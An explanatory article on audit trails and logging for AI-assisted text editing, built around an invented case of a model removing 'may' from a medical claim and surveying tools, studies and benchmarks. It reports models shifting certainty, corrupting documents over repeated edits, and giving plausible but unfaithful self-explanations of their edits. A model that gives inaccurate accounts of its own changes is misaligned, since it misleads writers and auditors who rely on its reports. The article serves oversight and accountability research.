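# Audit trails for AI-assisted editing: what logs and explanations can show about why a language model changed a text

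## What happens when a language model edits a text, and what does "why" mean?

An audit trail for AI-assisted editing records, in time order, the text and instruction a language model received, the text it produced, and who approved the result. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use language models to shorten, correct and rephrase their writing. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) cites an OpenAI study in which writing was the most common work-related use of ChatGPT, at about 40 percent of work messages. Much of this editing now happens inside the document. Microsoft Word and Grammarly offer agents, which are models that can act on files, and general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and Codex can open a draft and change it. The finished document rarely shows which request led to which change.

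*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes records that link technical events with approvals, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. Whether such a record can also show why a model made a particular change depends on how models produce changes and on what the person asking "why" wants to know.

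### How a model produces an edit

An edit is the difference between a text before and after a model has worked on it. The model starts from a context, which is everything it receives for one request: the document, the user's instruction, usually a system prompt, and sometimes retrieved material. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the provider (the company that supplies the model or tool) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its work), and the user usually can't see it. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) prints one from a research benchmark, written for a paraphrasing assistant, with instructions to return only the rewritten sentence, preserve names and numbers, and not explain the changes. Anyone using a tool with a similar prompt would get the new sentence without an explanation.

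Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From these the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can adjust. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context, and runs the model again for the next one. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of many small steps:

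p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

Here x is the context and y the output. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest one, a procedure known as greedy decoding. Ordinary models write strictly left to right, and Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, notes the consequence: once a token is out, the model can only follow a mistake with more text. (Diffusion models, which refine a whole text over many passes, are an exception.)

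Many editing tools have the model write the passage again. The model generates every word of the new version, including those that match the original, so the same process determines which words are kept and which are lost, with no separate act of editing. Other software then compares the two versions and computes a diff, a list of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A statement such as "the model deleted this word" describes a difference found by that comparison.

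Other tools have the model issue commands to find one string and replace it with another. Ordinary software carries out the commands and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Diab built an extreme version, a model that can only insert a token, move the cursor, delete, or stop. He compared it with a rewriting model of the same size trained on the same examples. On CoEdIT, a collection of editing tasks, the cursor model scored 7.2 points higher at 100 million parameters and 4.5 higher at 300 million, on a measure that compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in reference edits. It also needed only a third as many steps. The rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and, perhaps surprisingly, at leaving correct text alone. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the scores don't settle which design a product should use. Commands let an auditor's log record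 actual deletions, but the model still generates each command one token at a time, so recording a command doesn't explain why the model produced it.

### The lost "may"

In an invented example, a medical writer gives a model the sentence "The treatment may reduce relapse in some patients" and asks for something more concise. The model returns "The treatment reduces relapse in some patients", which is one word shorter but presents a possible effect as established.

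Suppose the tool rewrites the whole sentence, the model has just produced "The treatment", and only three tokens could come next. All numbers in this example, including the probabilities below, are illustrative.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| reduces | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| may | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| can | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

If the model samples "may", "reduce" almost certainly follows and the hedge stays. If it samples "reduces", the next token is "relapse" and the natural place for the hedge has passed. At temperature 1, about six in ten runs of this request would go the second way. The procedure has no step that deletes "may". Some models write intermediate reasoning text (chain of thought) before they answer, and that text might mention the hedge. The model also generates this text token by token, and it becomes part of the context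 for the answer.

Real models often make this kind of change. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models paraphrase or rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each output expressed more or less certainty than its source. Averaged over the tasks, 30 to 49.4 percent of outputs shifted in certainty, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But two raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and one of those, Llama 3.3, mostly lowered it on the radiology sentences. The percentages are rough because people agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, though the judging model matched the consensus of 129 human annotators more closely than the average annotator did.

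So what took the "may" out? There are at least four candidates.

1. **The request for concision.** "May" is a word that can go without breaking the grammar. Belem and colleagues did not test a request to be concise, but they found that the task matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted the certainty of 48.1 percent of the scientific findings when it paraphrased them and 74.8 percent when it rewrote them as news. They also checked whether certainty rose merely because the outputs were shorter, and length did not fully account for the effect.

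2. **A hidden house-style line.** Perhaps the deployer's system prompt contains "Write with confidence and avoid hedging". The writer never sees it, and would probably blame her own request. Added instructions do move results, at least in the opposite direction: when Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the share of shifted paraphrases fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. That is a real effect, and it still left two sentences in five altered.

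3. **A habit from training.** The model may lean towards confident phrasing whatever the request. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three commercial models revise 86 student essays from 2021. Even under an instruction to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning, and their revisions moved the essays in the same direction whichever model did the work. One student had written "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars"; the grammar edit dropped the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes, but a shared direction across three companies' models does look like something they learned.

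4. **Chance in sampling.** With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the same request will sometimes keep the hedge and sometimes lose it.

Chance cannot explain the general pattern, though it may still have determined how a particular sentence was changed. When Belem and colleagues switched to greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent across models, mostly towards greater certainty.

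The source of a trained habit is much less clear. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may absorb the confident conventions of science journalism, or that later training on human preferences may reward decisive answers, but they tested neither idea. They tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. *SciZoom* (2026) finds that hedging words became 22.8 percent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models spread, while assertive verbs held steady. That is consistent with AI-assisted writing, but counts across a whole field can't show what happened to one particular "may".

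The four candidates can also act together. The request, the house-style line and the training all contribute to the 0.60 probability of "reduces", and the draw then selects the word. If the probability would have been 0.35 without the house-style line (again an invented figure), the line made the edit more likely, but the edit could have happened without it. "The cause" of a sampled edit will often be a factor like this.

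### Four questions in one word

"Why did it change this?" can be a question about what changed, who or what changed it, what caused the change, or whether the change is justified. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, already separates "what happened" in a system from "how" it reached a decision and "why". Its "why" still covers both the reason for a decision and its meaning to the user, and an editor who complains that a model removed a hedge needs a finer division.

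The easiest question to answer is what changed, because a diff shows it completely. Here, "may reduce" became "reduces". The diff would look the same if a colleague had typed the new sentence by hand.

A passage's provenance is the record of which person, tool and request produced it. Xiao describes a researcher who found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student, looked up the recorded requests, and traced it to an earlier instruction so vague that the agent had altered another file as well. The record showed that the request came before the change, but the researcher had to judge that the request was too vague. Xiao notes that the record preserves the request and the observed change but does not establish that the agent understood what the author wanted. In the running example, even a perfect record of when the change was made and who accepted it would not show whether the house-style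 line had affected the edit.

A causal answer would show how much each of the four candidate causes contributed. Even with probabilities, it would not show whether patients are now reading a false sentence.

That last question needs a standard from outside the model, and medicine has one. The GRADE system rates how certain a body of medical evidence is, and *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) ties wording to the rating. A review should write that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome when certainty is low, that it "probably" or "likely" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and that it "reduces" it when certainty is high. Some of the people surveyed for the paper objected that "may" can be read as "may or may not", so the wording isn't self-explanatory. If the evidence for the treatment is weak, the edit misstates it, whatever caused the edit. If several good trials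 support the treatment, the new sentence is better than the old one, but the model was right by luck.

Fidelity to the source is a different standard. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) treats the original text as the norm and counts any broader conclusion as an overgeneralisation. Under a similar rule for hedges, the edit would be wrong even if the trials were excellent, because the writer asked for a shorter sentence and got a stronger one. An editor has to decide which standard applies, but doesn't need to know anything about tokens to do so. Nor does strong evidence for "reduces" explain what caused the model to write it, though it may justify keeping the word.

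### Logging and explaining

A log is a record of events written as they happen, such as a request, an output or an approval. An audit trail is a time-ordered log, protected against unnoticed alteration, from which others can reconstruct what was done and by whom. Logging deals with the first two questions, what changed and who or what changed it. It can also preserve evidence relevant to the third, why it changed. For example, a log that includes the system prompt shows that the house-style line was in the context, but not that the line made any difference. Ojewale and colleagues accept this limit for their own proposal, writing that audit trails offer traceability "but not causal explanation".

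Unlike a log, an explanation of an edit is meant to identify what produced it, so it can be wrong about the cause. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it identifies what produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the result.

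If the medical writer asks the model why it removed "may", it might reply that it did so to make the sentence more concise. This is a self-explanation, a reason that a model states for its own output. It is plausible because she asked for concision, but it is faithful only if that request caused the edit. If the house-style line caused it instead, the reply is wrong. A faithful account might be less satisfying, for example that a hidden instruction made "reduces" more likely and a random draw then selected it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models generate self-explanations by the same process as any other output, without access to information about that process, though *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations do help other models predict what the explaining model will do. If the tool saves the reply in its log, the log proves that the model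 gave this reason at that time, but not that the reason explains why it removed "may".

An investigator who wants the cause has other methods to try. A replay runs the recorded request again to see whether the same edit results. A counterfactual rerun changes one input, for instance by taking out the house-style line, and checks whether the edit still occurs. Interpretability, in the sense that researchers on language models give the word, looks for the cause in the model's internal computations. (NIST uses the same word for something else, the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose.)

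## What can a record of an AI edit contain?

Asking the medical writer is the simplest way to find out where the sentence about relapse came from, but a week later she may get it wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, each person saw forty of their own sentences mixed with twenty they had never worked on, and said where the idea and the wording had come from. They named the right source for 65.8 percent of the ideas and 72.8 percent of the sentences.

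Mixed work caused the most confusion. When people had done everything alone, they identified the source of the idea correctly about 92 percent of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, that fell to 37.7 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. AI editing looks more like the opposite mix, in which the chatbot words a person's own idea. There, people were right about the idea 64 percent of the time and about the wording 80 percent of the time. In both mixes, people felt about as sure of the idea's source when they were wrong as when they were right. Nobody in the study edited an existing text or was warned of a memory test, so a writer might do better with a sentence in her own manuscript. But she can't remember the house-style line, because she never saw it.

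### The fields of a full record

A full record contains what went into the request, what the model returned, and what people then did with the result. The table shows an invented record for the running example, assuming the deployer's editing tool sent the sentence to a provider's model.

| Field | Entry | Who can record it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before | "The treatment may reduce relapse in some patients", plus the rest of the document | User, deployer | Evidence that the hedge was ever there |
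| Text after | "The treatment reduces relapse in some patients" | User, deployer, provider | The model's own wording, once somebody revises it |
| Request | "Make this sentence more concise" | User, deployer, provider | Any way to tell whether the edit went beyond the instruction |
| System prompt | "Write with confidence and avoid hedging" | Whoever wrote it, here the deployer | The house-style line as a possible cause |
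| Retrieved material | Two pages of a journal's style guide | Whoever runs the search, here the deployer | Wording or advice that the model may have copied |
| Model version | Name and exact build | Deployer for the name, provider for the build | Which model to test |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 | Deployer for what it requested, provider for what it applied | Whether chance could have played a part |
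| Tool calls | None; the model returned the whole sentence | Deployer | Whether the model issued an edit command or other software computed the difference |
| Time | Request 14:02, approval 14:05 | Deployer, provider | The order of events |
| User | The writer's account | Deployer | Whom to ask |
| Human decision | Accepted without changes | Deployer's editor | Whether anyone approved the new wording |

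No single party can fill in every row. A writer who works in a chat window can save the original and edited texts, her request and the time. The deployer's software assembles the context, so it can log its own system prompt, the retrieved pages and the settings it requested. Only the provider can confirm which build of the model ran and whether the provider added its own instructions. Providers may also withhold a model's reasoning text, which prevents the deployer from logging it.

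A record can contain the model's full input as well as the sentence that changed. That input may have been the whole document, and a line two paragraphs earlier, such as "Three trials confirmed the effect", could have made the model more likely to write "reduces". An investigator who has only the changed sentence can't test whether it did.

Records should describe the human decision in more detail than they usually do. A click on "accept" shows that the writer approved the new sentence, but not that she noticed the missing hedge, and it is weaker evidence of approval if the same click accepted thirty edits at once. The record should also show if she puts "may" back the next day. Ojewale and colleagues describe a larger case, a hypothetical hospital that finds delayed follow-ups among patients whose visit notes an AI assistant had drafted. Its investigators need to know which version of the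 assistant and which prompt templates were in use, and how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits.

One of the four candidate causes, a habit from training, has no row of its own. Such a habit comes from the training data, and Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that nobody can currently trace a model's output back to the data behind it. The closest entry is the model version.

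### Tying each request to its change

Reactant, the tool that Xiao built, records several of these fields for documents that a general-purpose AI agent edits as plain text files. The writer puts her request inside the document. Next to the sentence about relapse she would type an annotation such as `@edit: shorten`, in angle brackets. She can mark off the stretch that the agent may change, and she can mark words that it must preserve exactly. (Marking "may" would have been wise.)

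When she starts the tool, the agent reads the document and starts on the first annotation. Before the agent edits anything, an ordinary program that Xiao calls the kernel compares the file with the last recorded version. If the two differ, someone has changed the text outside Reactant, and the kernel logs that change as "unbound", meaning no recorded request explains it. The kernel then saves a snapshot of the current text and gives the agent a copy of the files to work on.

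After editing the copy, the agent submits what Xiao calls a "structured edit witness", a list of the changes it declares it has made. Each entry gives a kind of change (added, deleted or transformed), the text concerned and its position in the old or new version. For the lost "may", the list could look like this:

```
{"kind": "deleted",
 "before": {"range": [14, 18], "text": "may "},
 "after": null}
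{"kind": "transformed",
 "before": {"range": [18, 24], "text": "reduce"},
 "after": {"range": [14, 21], "text": "reduces"}}
```

The numbers are character positions, counted from the start of the sentence. The kernel checks that the quoted text appears at those positions in the two snapshots, and that the declared changes and the unchanged text together reproduce the new version. If both checks pass, the kernel stores the snapshots, the exact request and the witness together and updates the real document. It also stores the name of the editing routine and whatever the agent platform reports about the model, such as its name. The agent then moves on to the next annotation, so three annotations leave three separate records, whereas a chat request that combined all three would leave one.

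The witness is included because snapshots don't show how the old wording relates to the new. The text can end up the same whether the agent corrects a word or deletes it and writes a new one. With declared links, a reader can trace a phrase back through versions that contain none of its present words. But these links are only what the agent declared. In the example, it could equally have declared a single transformation, from "may reduce" to "reduces", and the kernel would have accepted that too, because it also reproduces the new sentence. If the agent had rewritten the sentence from left to right and written the list afterwards, neither list would describe a step it took.

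Xiao calls the procedure a "verified transaction protocol", using "verified" to mean only that the witness is consistent with the snapshots. The check does not establish that the new text is correct or that the agent understood the request, so the edit that dropped "may" would pass.

Xiao wrote the paper about Reactant partly with Reactant, and reports the edit history of the paper's introduction. The history has 62 recorded states: a starting version, 38 results of recorded requests, and 23 states with no recorded request. Of the 38 requests, 18 were general edits and 8 were proofreading; the others filled in placeholders, added citations or discussed the text with the agent. More than a third of the steps after the starting version therefore have no request attached, even though the tool's inventor was using it. Such a step might be a comma that someone typed or a paragraph pasted in from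 another chatbot, and the record doesn't distinguish between the two. The counts also don't show how much of the text each kind of step produced.

An edit history can be quite informative when it includes the requests. Xiao traces a phrase about "faster editing" in the published introduction back through four requests. One drafted the argument, another added a source, a third replaced that source with the original paper, and the last was an instruction to drop the paper's name and say how the point fits earlier findings. One of three colleagues who used Reactant for over four months would ask an agent to read the records and explain why a sentence read as it did, then check the answer against the history, which seems sensible. Xiao presents the colleagues' accounts as examples of use and has not compared Reactant with other tools.

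Xiao's list of stored fields has no entry for a system prompt, sampling settings or human approval, all of which are rows in the full record. If the house-style line were in the agent's system prompt, the record would not show it. Files that the agent read as background appear only as hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. Anyone with a copy of a file can compute its hash to confirm that the copy matches, but nobody can turn the hash back into the text.

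### Writing tools that keep the text

Reactant works with any editor that saves plain text. Most other tools of this kind depend on the writer staying in one environment, which she leaves when she copies and pastes. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 US professionals, 80 percent of whom used chat-based models to edit documents. Most merged the suggestions into their drafts by hand, and 17 percent said they copied the model's version whole. Either way, neither program has a complete record of the edit.

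Laban and colleagues built an editor, InkSync, in which the model must return each suggestion as a record with the original words, the replacement, the component that proposed it, and a flag for new information. The writer accepts or dismisses each suggestion, and an auditor can later view all the model-written text that is still in the document. In a user study, a procedure for checking flagged suggestions cut the number of inaccurate edits people accepted by 44 percent, and the audit view helped identify up to 73 percent of inaccurate edits. These are good results for invented facts, but it is less clear that they carry over to lost hedges, because the model sets the flag, and an edit that leaves "reduces" without its hedge adds no name, date or figure that would obviously count as new information.

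HaLLMark, which Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) present in *The HaLLMark Effect*, keeps every prompt and response and links them to the passages where the writer used them. It labels text she pastes from a response "AI-written" and removes the label from any part she rewrites. So a writer who pasted the relapse sentence and then restored "may reduce" would see those words marked as her own and the rest as the AI's, although she had originally written nearly all of the rest too. The label depends on where the current characters came from, not on who thought of the sentence. She can also mark text as "AI-influenced" by hand, since the designers found no automatic method reliable enough.

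Hoque and colleagues deliberately let writers edit HaLLMark's history because they meant the tool to help writers measure their own compliance with publishers' rules, not to enforce them. Most of the policies they reviewed exempted common editorial help, such as grammar checks and paraphrasing, from disclosure. In the running example, the request for a more concise sentence would probably fall under that exemption, so the strengthened medical claim would also go unreported. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) notes that a writer can export the HaLLMark history of prompts, responses and edits, so she could still provide the details if someone asked.

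*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) makes the editing history visible in the finished text. Drawings of masking tape mark passages that the AI inserted, and smudges mark passages whose tone it changed. Clicking on a mark opens the AI's original wording, the writer's prompt, or AI drafts that the writer rejected. Such records rarely include rejected text, though it is good evidence that a person exercised judgment. In a test with 70 people, those who used DraftMarks had a better understanding of how an essay was written than those who had the essay and the chat history side by side.

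Two other tools focus on how text entered the document. Grammarly Authorship, as Xiao describes it, distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports and can replay the writing. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing platform that records the session, including any AI help it provides, and produces a sealed certificate with logs, a replay and the results of checks for unusual behaviour, such as automated typing. Both would help a student show that she wrote her own essay. The prompt and the exact response matter more than the keystrokes for finding out what removed a "may".

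### Organisational logs that keep references

Ojewale and colleagues propose a rather different kind of record, an audit trail that organisations keep of a language model's whole life, from the choice of training data and base model to testing, deployment and monitoring. Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, and data that exposes later tampering. The same sequence includes people's decisions, which can be approvals, waivers of normal controls or attestations (signed-off statements, for instance that someone completed an evaluation), with the reasons and the person responsible for each.

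This trail records prompt changes, which the writing tools leave out. Suppose the deployer's communications team added the house-style line in March. The trail would contain an event for the changed prompt template and, if the deployer followed the proposal, an approval with a name and a rationale. An investigator could then check, as a lead, whether lost hedges became more common after that date. The trail shows much less about an individual sentence. In the software prototype, the component that logs requests and responses stores their hashes, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. If the investigator had both candidate sentences, she might use the hash to confirm which one the model returned, provided she could reconstruct the logged response exactly, including the spaces. Without the candidate sentences, she would learn only that a request had taken place.

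Microsoft Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant built into Word and other Microsoft programs, has similar audit records. According to Microsoft's documentation, the common fields show who used Copilot, when, and in which application. They list the files Copilot accessed, with each file's name and location and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. They can also give the model's name, version and publisher. The field for messages contains an identifier for each prompt and response, a flag that tells them apart, and another for attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but none of the common fields contains the text of the prompts or responses.

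For the relapse sentence, such a record would show that the writer used Copilot in Word at 14:02 with a particular document open. It wouldn't show that she asked for concision or that "may" disappeared. To find that out, someone would have to locate the messages in another store, if one still held them, and compare saved versions of the document. Copilot's log has also missed some file accesses in the past, so even the reference to the document can be missing. The common fields don't include the system prompt, the temperature or the user's decision to keep the new text. This design is reasonable for a security team that wants to know who opened which confidential file, but it doesn't help an editor who wants to know why the text changed.

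### The case against keeping everything

Ojewale and colleagues argue that tools should log as little personal or sensitive content as possible, use metadata instead of raw text where they can, and redact or aggregate the rest, rather than store every field in full. The medical writer's document, for example, may contain unpublished trial results, and the retrieved material might include patient records. If the tool saves the whole context for every request, forty edits can produce forty copies of the draft, including sentences she later deleted because they were wrong, libellous or confidential. Anyone who gains access to the log can read all of this, and a company may protect its logs much less carefully than the document itself.

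Deployers and providers also have secrets to protect, including system prompts. Some vendors avoid the problem by keeping less. Axon, for example, designed Draft One, its tool for drafting police reports, so that it does not retain the drafts it generates.

A detailed log also records the writer's behaviour, such as how long she hesitated, how often she asked for help and what she tried before she settled on a sentence. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs must not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, and they want access to the logs to be logged too. Even a log that nobody misuses can change how people write. In the HaLLMark study, 13 creative writers each wrote one story with HaLLMark and another with an ordinary chat interface and a text editor. On average, text taken directly from the AI made up 13.7 percent of the story in the ordinary interface and 3.5 percent with HaLLMark,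 although the writers sent about as many prompts in both. Several said HaLLMark's display made them more deliberate, and some thought it could make writers nervous about how readers or publishers would judge them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Plotania* that visible attribution made people more aware of the AI's contributions but caused "identity anxiety" and reduced their use of AI.

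Whether that is a drawback depends on the setting. A teacher may be glad that students rely on the model less, but an employer who bought the tool to save time may not want staff to use it less. Staff who dislike the record can also paste their text into a personal chatbot account. The employer then has no log, and a copy of the draft is on someone else's servers.

A workable compromise is to split the record in two. The audit trail, which many people can read, holds times, identifiers, approvals and hashes. A separate store with tighter access and a deletion date holds the texts, requests and system prompts. Ojewale and colleagues suggest something similar, with redacted summaries that point to fuller internal logs. For records that cross company boundaries, they propose signed references in place of the underlying material. For a medical manuscript, it seems worth keeping the full context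 of each accepted edit at least until publication, while keystrokes add little. The deletion date needs some thought because, once the texts and requests are gone, the hashes can still confirm a copy that someone else has kept, but nobody can use them to run the request again.

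## What does comparing the text before and after show?

Two saved versions of a document are enough to establish what changed between them, even if the request and the system prompt are no longer available. A short program can list the changes without the provider's help and give the same result every time. Applying the listed changes to the old text reproduces the new text exactly. But the list doesn't show which old word became which new one, or whether the meaning changed.

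### The shortest list of changes

There are many ways to turn one sentence into another. A program could delete all eight words of the medical writer's sentence and insert the seven words of the model's version, which would be correct and useless. A diff program therefore looks for a list with as few operations as possible. The textbook method solves the problem for the first few words of each text and builds up from there. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of operations that turns the first i words of the old text into the first j words of the new one. If deleting, inserting and replacing a word each cost 1, then

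D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

where c is 0 if the i-th old word and the j-th new word are the same, and 1 if they differ. The first option deletes an old word, the second inserts a new one, and the third pairs the two words, keeping or replacing the old one. The starting values are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. The program fills in a table of these numbers, then traces its choices back from the last cell to recover the list of changes.

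In the running example, "The treatment" and "relapse in some patients" match and cost nothing. That leaves "may reduce" on one side and "reduces" on the other:

| Old words covered | No new word yet | "reduces" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| may | 1 | 1 |
| may reduce | 2 | 2 |

The program can reach the 2 in the last cell in two ways. It can delete "may" and replace "reduce" with "reduces", or it can replace "may" with "reduces" and delete "reduce". Both use two edits, the minimum, so the program's choice depends on the order in which it happens to check its options.

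Most readers will prefer the first list because "reduce" and "reduces" look alike. A program that counts characters instead of words would also select the first list, which takes 5 changes (removing "may" and a space, and adding an "s"), over the second, which takes 14. But this similarity in spelling isn't evidence of what the model did. If the model rewrote the whole sentence from left to right, it converted neither word into "reduces".

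Some programs allow only deletions and insertions. They keep the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, here six words, so the number of operations is 8 + 7 − 2 × 6 = 3. The program lists "may" and "reduce" as deleted and "reduces" as inserted. This is arguably the least misleading of the three lists, because it doesn't imply that one word replaced another.

The choice affects what an auditor finds. A search of thousands of diffs for deleted hedges will turn up "may" under the first list but miss it under the second, where the program has recorded it as a replacement. It would be safer to search for hedges that appear in the old passage but not in the new one, whatever the operation. The pairing also affects whether "reduces" is credited to the writer, as their own verb with a new ending, or to the model, as a word it supplied. In Reactant, Xiao has the agent declare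 which pairing it made.

A simple diff shows a moved paragraph as a long deletion and insertion, so a reader can easily miss a "may" that was dropped in the move. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, has rules of thumb for tracking moved or copied passages. Comparing snapshots shows only the net change between them. If the model strengthened a claim on Tuesday and the writer restored it on Wednesday, comparing Monday's draft with Friday's reveals neither edit.

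### Small diffs and large changes of meaning

The edit that removed "may" touched 5 of the sentence's 49 characters. If the model had instead written "In some patients, the treatment may lower the risk of relapse", a diff would have marked most of the sentence, even though the claim would have barely changed. Changing one letter turns "now approved" into "not approved". So a reviewer who checks a document's longest changes first may reach the removed hedge last or not at all.

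A diff also leaves out sentences that should have changed but did not. If a model changes "may reduce relapse" to "reduces relapse" in the abstract but not in the discussion, the diff shows only the change to the abstract. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests for such omissions in scientific manuscripts, where changing one fact requires changing other statements that depend on it. On 461 hard cases from 89 manuscripts, in which the dependent statement only implied or paraphrased the fact, the best of five systems missed roughly 30 percent, and the weakest repaired only about 15 percent. These figures are approximate because a model did part of the scoring.

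Comparison works better when the reviewer knows the smallest adequate edit. For *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), researchers inserted errors into computer code, so they knew the minimal repair and could count any further change as excess. Some repairs passed all the tests but still contained many excess changes. Among the openly available models tested, an explicit instruction to preserve the rest of the code reduced the excess and produced more correct repairs. A request to fix one misspelled word in a manuscript is similar, but a request to make the text more concise is not, because nobody can say in advance which words have to be cut.

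### Damage over a chain of edits

A long document may pass through a model many times, and small losses can accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a test covering 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Testing edits at this scale would normally require someone to write a correct answer for each one, so DELEGATE-52 uses edits that can be undone. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by expense category, then, in a fresh session, merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts.

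Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. The score after k interactions is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ_(k/2))

where s is the original document, ŝ_(k/2) is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the results show as a percentage. Each domain has its own version of sim. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40, 40 and 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, while changing it to 800 grams costs a lot. This is roughly what a reader would want from a comparison and what a diff cannot provide.

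All 19 models lost content. The three best did as follows:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one sudden loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

The average loss was about 25 percent for these three and 50 percent for all 19. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 percent as a share of document content, which is fair only if readers remember that the score is weighted, so a single wrong quantity can lower it more than several lost words. Results also depended heavily on the kind of document, and length mattered too. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 domains. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on 1,000-token documents and at 59.9 on 10,000-token documents.

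A few bad round trips accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, while many others were nearly perfect. An auditor with a snapshot of every step could therefore find most of the damage in a few places, whereas someone with only the first and last versions would have to sort through all of it at once. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors into it, and checking that every item is still there won't catch those errors.

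Four GPT models repeated the test with tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and ended on average 6 points lower than without them. GPT 5.4 went from 71.5 to 68.3. A search-and-replace command leaves the rest of a file alone, but the models often used the tools to write out files themselves, which gives up much of that advantage. Laban and colleagues call their setup basic, and a product built for one kind of document could do better.

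The most useful finding for audit trails may be that general-purpose comparisons did badly. Laban and colleagues rescored 9,851 of the returned documents with methods that use no knowledge of the domain, including character-level edit distance, measures of word overlap, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and a language model asked to rate the match. On the harder half of the sample, where the returned document was within 20 percent of the original's length, GPT 5.4 as judge did best. Its rank correlation with the domain-specific score was 0.474, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That accounts for about 22 percent of the variance (0.474 squared), and the other methods accounted for less. On the full sample, the judge's correlation was 0.634, or about 40 percent of the variance, because a document that has lost half its length is easy to mark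 down.

Edit distance and word overlap scored harmless rewording too low, while embeddings and model judges scored damaged documents too high because they still looked much like the originals. Embeddings and model judges could also miss the change when a sentence has lost only its "may". Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the domain-specific programs, which Laban and colleagues acknowledge have blind spots, but the programs would need a great many blind spots to account for the generic methods' poor results.

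DELEGATE-52 doesn't measure how often models drop hedges. It requires edits that can be reversed in only one correct way, which rules out "improve the style" and would rule out "make this more concise", because nobody could tell from the shorter sentence that a "may" had been cut. A low score doesn't show whether the forward or the backward step did the damage, and a high score may follow a poor edit that was easy to reverse. In a separate check, about one step in six carried out only part of the instruction, which probably makes the models look better than they are. On the other hand, nobody reviewed the work between steps. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success or overall ability, and noted that production systems can reduce such losses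 by verifying the work.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Within the GPT family, final scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months to March 2026, the date of the newest model tested, so current models may well lose less. Better editing models don't fix the weakness of generic comparison, however.

### Labels for the purpose of an edit

A list of changes is easier to review if each change has an edit-intention label, such as "grammar", "clarity" or "change of meaning". A reviewer could then skip the grammar fixes and read only the changes of meaning, which might save hours on a long manuscript.

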